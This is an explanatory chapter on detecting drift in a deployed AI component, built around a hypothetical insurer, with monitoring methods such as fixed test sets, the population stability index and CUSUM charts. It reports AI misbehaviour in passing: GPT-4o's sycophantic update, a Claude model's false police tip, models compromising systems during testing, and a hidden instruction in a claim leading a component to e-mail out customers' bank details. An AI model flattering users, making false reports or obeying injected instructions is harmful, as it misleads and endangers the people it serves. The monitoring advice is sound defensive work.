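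Practice may work better when people find out how they did. It should cover judgment as well as routine handling, since the airline pilots in Casner's study had more trouble with the mental side of flying than with handling the plane. The insurer could have each reviewer decide ten claims a day before seeing the component's answer. When the reviewer and the component disagree, a colleague should work out which was right and tell the reviewer.

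## How a trusted component changes, and how to notice

Practice may keep the insurer's reviewers sharp, but they also need to know whether the component they are checking is still the one the insurer approved. The supplier may have replaced the model, customers may have started sending in different claims, or a colleague may have connected the component to the e-mail system. Performance drift shows up in the error rate, if someone measures it, but capability drift usually doesn't.

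| What changes | What the insurer might see | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or the software and settings around it | The component starts misreading dates | Performance, and also capability if the new version can do more |
| The inputs shift | More of the claims are about fires | Performance |
| Someone adds a tool or a permission | The component can now send e-mail | Capability |
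| Users find a new use | Staff ask it whether a customer is lying | Capability, because nobody reviewed that use |
| Someone finds a better way to prompt it | It turns out to be able to write working computer code | Capability, although the model could do this all along |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to make impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

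The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the test results and user feedback. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

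OpenAI recovered quickly, and it was unusually well placed to do so. It had a huge number of users, staff who spent the weekend watching how those users reacted, and an older version ready to go back to.

### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

A component can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computer systems lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. The first began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much worse. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that the fault affected 16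 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

The other two faults disrupted the step in which a model picks its next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A temporary fix from December 2024 had masked the other until August, when engineers removed the fix because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The Therac-20's hardware had similarly masked a software fault.

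Anthropic's tests missed the decline, and the first fault lasted a month. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and that privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

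Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium.
- On March 26 it released a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.
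- On April 16 it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

Weeks of testing had found no harm from the word limit, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in one measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, were unaffected throughout. A customer who asked whether the model was still the same would have received an accurate yes, but that answer would not have revealed the drop.

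### One sepsis tool in many hospitals

The inputs to a component can change while the component stays the same. In medicine, RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and healthcare infrastructure as possible causes.

Epic's sepsis tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, which shows how much the setting can matter. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which only 12 percent of the first version's alerts were correct. These problems occurred even though the tool used a form of logistic regression, an old and familiar method.

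Epic then produced a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four large American health systems. Such tools are usually judged by the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new version achieved between 0.82 and 0.92, but performance varied widely between institutions and it still gave many false alerts. The paper recommends that every hospital test the tool on its own patients, and reports that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

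These studies compare different places, so they don't prove that the tool got worse over time in any of them. But a hospital whose patients or record-keeping change is in much the same position as one that has just installed the tool.

### New access, new uses and hidden abilities

Capability drift often begins with a sensible improvement. Boeing, for instance, had a good reason to give MCAS more power over the stabilizer, and kept the software's name and hazard class. At the insurer, someone might let the component send e-mail so it can ask customers for missing receipts.

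Users can start using a component for a new purpose without anyone's approval, and this can make its mistakes more serious even if the component itself hasn't changed. OpenAI writes that one of its biggest lessons from the sycophancy episode was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery is a nuisance when the model is drafting a memo, but it can do real damage when the user is deciding whether to leave a marriage.

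Better prompting can reveal abilities that reviewers never saw. Anthropic says that a model's output generally improves the longer it reasons, so a customer who raises the effort setting from medium to high gets a more capable component under the same name. The context given to the model also matters. After finding the March bug, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code and all the related code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

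### Why people miss the change

A component's name usually stays the same when the component changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It did not actively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later admitted that it had given too little detail in its release notes about what had changed. A contract or an approval that mentioned only "GPT-4o" would have covered all of these versions.

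An average can also hardly change while a few customers get much worse service. Misdirected requests never made up more than 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, but McAllister reports that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one. The fault was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests probably went there too, so a few customers could have had many of the bad responses.

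Even the choice of what to average changes the score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that Epic's second version scored 0.86 when researchers judged it once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction. By the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses and doctors get alerts one at a time, so the lower score is closer to their experience.

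Suppose the insurer's 10,000 daily claims are for water, storm, theft or fire losses. The component makes a mistake, usually one as small as a misread date, on 0.3 percent of water and storm claims, 1 percent of theft claims and 12 percent of fire claims. Only one claim in 20 is for a fire, so its overall error rate is still 1 percent, and a manager who looks only at that number will never learn that the component is bad at fire claims.

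Tests tend to cover the tasks and faults someone has already thought of. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not yet added a test for it to its release process. Anthropic's tests in 2025 did not distinguish working systems from broken ones reliably enough. In 2026, many of its staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one.

Finally, it may be nobody's job to notice a change. At the insurer, the technology department might manage the contract, the claims department use the results and the supplier control the model, with each assuming that another is checking for changes. Even inside one company, the link between a change and its effects is easy to miss. When complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with the server change made that day.

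The delay can be long even for a developer watching its own model. On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic published its wider findings on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The insurer's component would decide 720,000 claims in 72 days.

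So the insurer should name one person who receives the supplier's notices, the test results and the complaints, and who can switch the component off or go back to an earlier version.

### Rerunning a fixed set of tests

The simplest way to notice a change is to give every version the same questions. The insurer could collect 2,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it has carefully established. It should take 500 of each kind, because a random 2,000 would include only about 100 fire claims. On this set, the approved version would get about 68 claims wrong, 60 of them fire claims.

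Suppose a new version gets 80 wrong. Two separate samples of claims could easily differ by that much through luck, but these are the same claims, so the insurer can look at the ones where the two versions differ. Say the new version gets 18 claims wrong that the old one got right, and six right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of those 24 claims would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of 18 or more favoring the old one would be about 1 percent. The new version is probably worse, and the supplier can investigate those 18 claims.

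The insurer should use the same set of test claims for each version of the model so that the scores remain comparable. It can add a second set for faults it discovers later, and should keep both sets from the supplier, which might otherwise train the model on them. The insurer should also run each claim several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days.

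None of Claude's faults in 2025 came with a new model name, so a test that runs only on new versions would not have run. The insurer should also rerun the set every week or so, through the same connection and with the same settings it uses for real claims. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

### The population stability index

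A fixed test set can't reveal that customers have started sending different claims, because the test claims never change. Lenders have a standard tool for this, the population stability index. As *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* explains, it measures how far the present mix of borrowers differs from the mix at the time when the scorecard was developed. To calculate it, a lender sorts cases into groups and adds up, over all the groups,

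(share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A group adds nothing if its share has stayed the same, and adds a positive amount if its share has either grown or shrunk. Suppose a dry summer brings the insurer many more fires:

| Kind of claim | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Storm | 30% | 30% | 0 |
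| Theft | 15% | 22% | 0.027 |
| Fire | 5% | 13% | 0.076 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.157** |

By custom, lenders ignore an index below 0.10, look into one between 0.10 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major change. The insurer should therefore investigate. It would find that the component's overall error rate has risen from 1 to 2 percent because it now receives far more of the claims it was always bad at, though it is no worse at any kind of claim than before. Retraining it on last year's mix would do little good. Sending fire claims to staff would cut the component's errors to about 0.4 percent of all claims, though staff make mistakes too.

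The limits of 0.10 and 0.25 have no good theoretical basis, and the right limits depend on the numbers of groups and cases. With ten equally common groups and only 100 claims, the index would exceed 0.10 about a third of the time by chance. With 10,000 claims, even an index of 0.01 would almost certainly reflect a real change, though perhaps not one that matters.

The index's great advantage is speed. A lender may wait a year to learn who defaults, and the insurer may wait months for a complaint, but with the index either can compare this week's applicants with last year's on the same day. The insurer can also include all 10,000 claims, since it doesn't need to know which decisions were right.

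But the index covers only the characteristics someone chose to record. It would not have detected the failure of the subprime default models, because the loan officers' lost knowledge had never been in the data. And if a gang started putting a magic phrase into its water claims, the share of water claims might barely change.

### A running total of errors

To catch a rise in the error rate itself, the insurer has to check some decisions and count the mistakes. At the stage where it checks 100 claims a day, it expects one error a day. If the rate doubles it should expect two, but one and two are hard to tell apart on any single day. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by letting small excesses build up:

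today's total = yesterday's total + today's errors − 1.5

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The insurer subtracts 1.5 because that is halfway between the one error it expects and the two it wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the halfway value gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms. (His result is for continuous measurements, but it is close enough for counts like these.) While errors stay around one a day, the total keeps falling back to zero. When they average two, it climbs by about half a point a day. The insurer investigates once the total reaches 4:

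| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 claims | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |

If the error rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, this chart takes about seven and a half days on average to raise the alarm. In that time the component makes 75,000 decisions and gets about 1,500 wrong, of which the reviewers see only about 15. At the old rate, it would have gotten about 750 wrong.

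Even if nothing has changed, the chart raises a false alarm about three times a year. The insurer can afford this, because it can respond to each alarm by checking 1,000 claims the next day for $2,000. That check should find about ten errors if the error rate hasn't changed and about 20 if it has doubled.

Lowering the threshold to 3 would cut the delay to under six days but cause a false alarm about every 54 days. The insurer could instead drop the running total and investigate after any day with four or more errors. That would take about seven days to catch the doubling, about as long as the chart, but cause more than twice as many false alarms.

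Checking more claims helps far more than adjusting the threshold. With 1,000 checks a day, a suitable chart would catch the same doubling in a day or two. Prathapan, a research fellow at the FDA, has presented a tool that does these calculations for medical AI. The user enters an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the tool works out the chart's settings and the likely delay.

All of this assumes that reviewers find the errors in the claims they check. If they stop paying attention, the error count falls and the chart shows an improvement even if the component hasn't improved. If reviewers check 100 claims a day, a component with a 1 percent error rate should have no errors on about 37 percent of days, but the chance of five such days in a row is less than 1 percent. Five perfect days in a row are therefore a reason to test the reviewers with planted errors.

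The chart also needs correct answers within a reasonable time, and a hospital may not have them. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. It proposes using a group of other models to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and reports a test of the idea on software that detects brain bleeds. A sudden rise in uncertain cases would be a useful early warning. Agreement among the models is much weaker evidence that the software is still working properly, because models often make the same mistakes.

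### Catching capability drift

Suppose the insurer does let its component send e-mail. The component still decides 99 percent of claims correctly, the mix of claims stays the same, and the running total keeps returning to zero. But anyone who hides an instruction in a claim might now get it to e-mail them another customer's bank details. The test set, the index and the chart would not detect this, because they cover only the component's old job. An upgraded model could even improve on all three while gaining abilities that make an attack worse.

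The insurer first needs an inventory of everything the component can read, change, spend or send, including who approved each permission and why. Software can then compare the inventory with the system's actual settings every night and report any difference.

Some access will not appear in the settings. If the component can read a shared folder, it can read whatever a colleague puts there next month. If the maker of its search tool adds a way to fill in forms, the component may be able to fill in forms too. The insurer should therefore also test the component's access, for example by telling it to open an outside website and confirming that the attempt fails. Even a leading developer can be wrong about this kind of access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a partner had left a test environment connected to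 the internet.

The insurer should then test for abilities that the job doesn't require. A claims component doesn't need to write working software, find a stranger's home address, imitate a manager's writing style or split a large payment into smaller ones under its limit. If the new version can do one of these things and the approved version couldn't, it hasn't failed, but the people who signed the original permission were judging a less capable component. Those people might respond by taking away a tool, or by deciding that the ability is harmless where the component is used.

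To give the model its best chance of succeeding at these tests, testers should use the highest effort setting, supply any helpful background and try several ways of asking, since a determined outsider or a curious employee will do the same. Even then, the tests are much better at showing that an ability exists than at ruling one out.

Not every component needs them. A program that only gives X-rays a score between 0 and 1 can't write e-mails, whatever input it gets. The inventory is enough for such a program, and the change to watch for is a hospital acting on the score without a radiologist.

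The remaining safeguard is to repeat the review after any change in version or access, so those changes belong among the insurer's review triggers. Fifteen days of full checking cost $300,000. If a supplier updated its model every month and the insurer repeated the full check each time, the insurer would spend $3.6 million a year, mostly on checking harmless updates.

The insurer can handle routine updates more cheaply by running the old and new versions side by side for a week, with only the old one's decisions taking effect. If they disagree on 1 percent of claims, reviewers have 100 disagreements a day to settle, at a cost of $200. Unlike the fixed test set, this comparison uses real, current claims, but it won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. If the new version does well in the comparison, passes the fixed tests and shows no worrying new abilities, it can take over without a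 return to full checking. Every new permission should require a new signature, since the insurer chooses when to grant one and can wait until someone has thought it through.

All this depends on whether the insurer can keep the old version running. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter, but they eventually retire them, and even a frozen model can have the kind of server fault that Claude had. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update in about a day because it still had the previous version and controlled the servers. The insurer controls neither, so before it drops any of its checks on the model, it should get a contract that guarantees advance notice of changes and the right to go back to the previous version.
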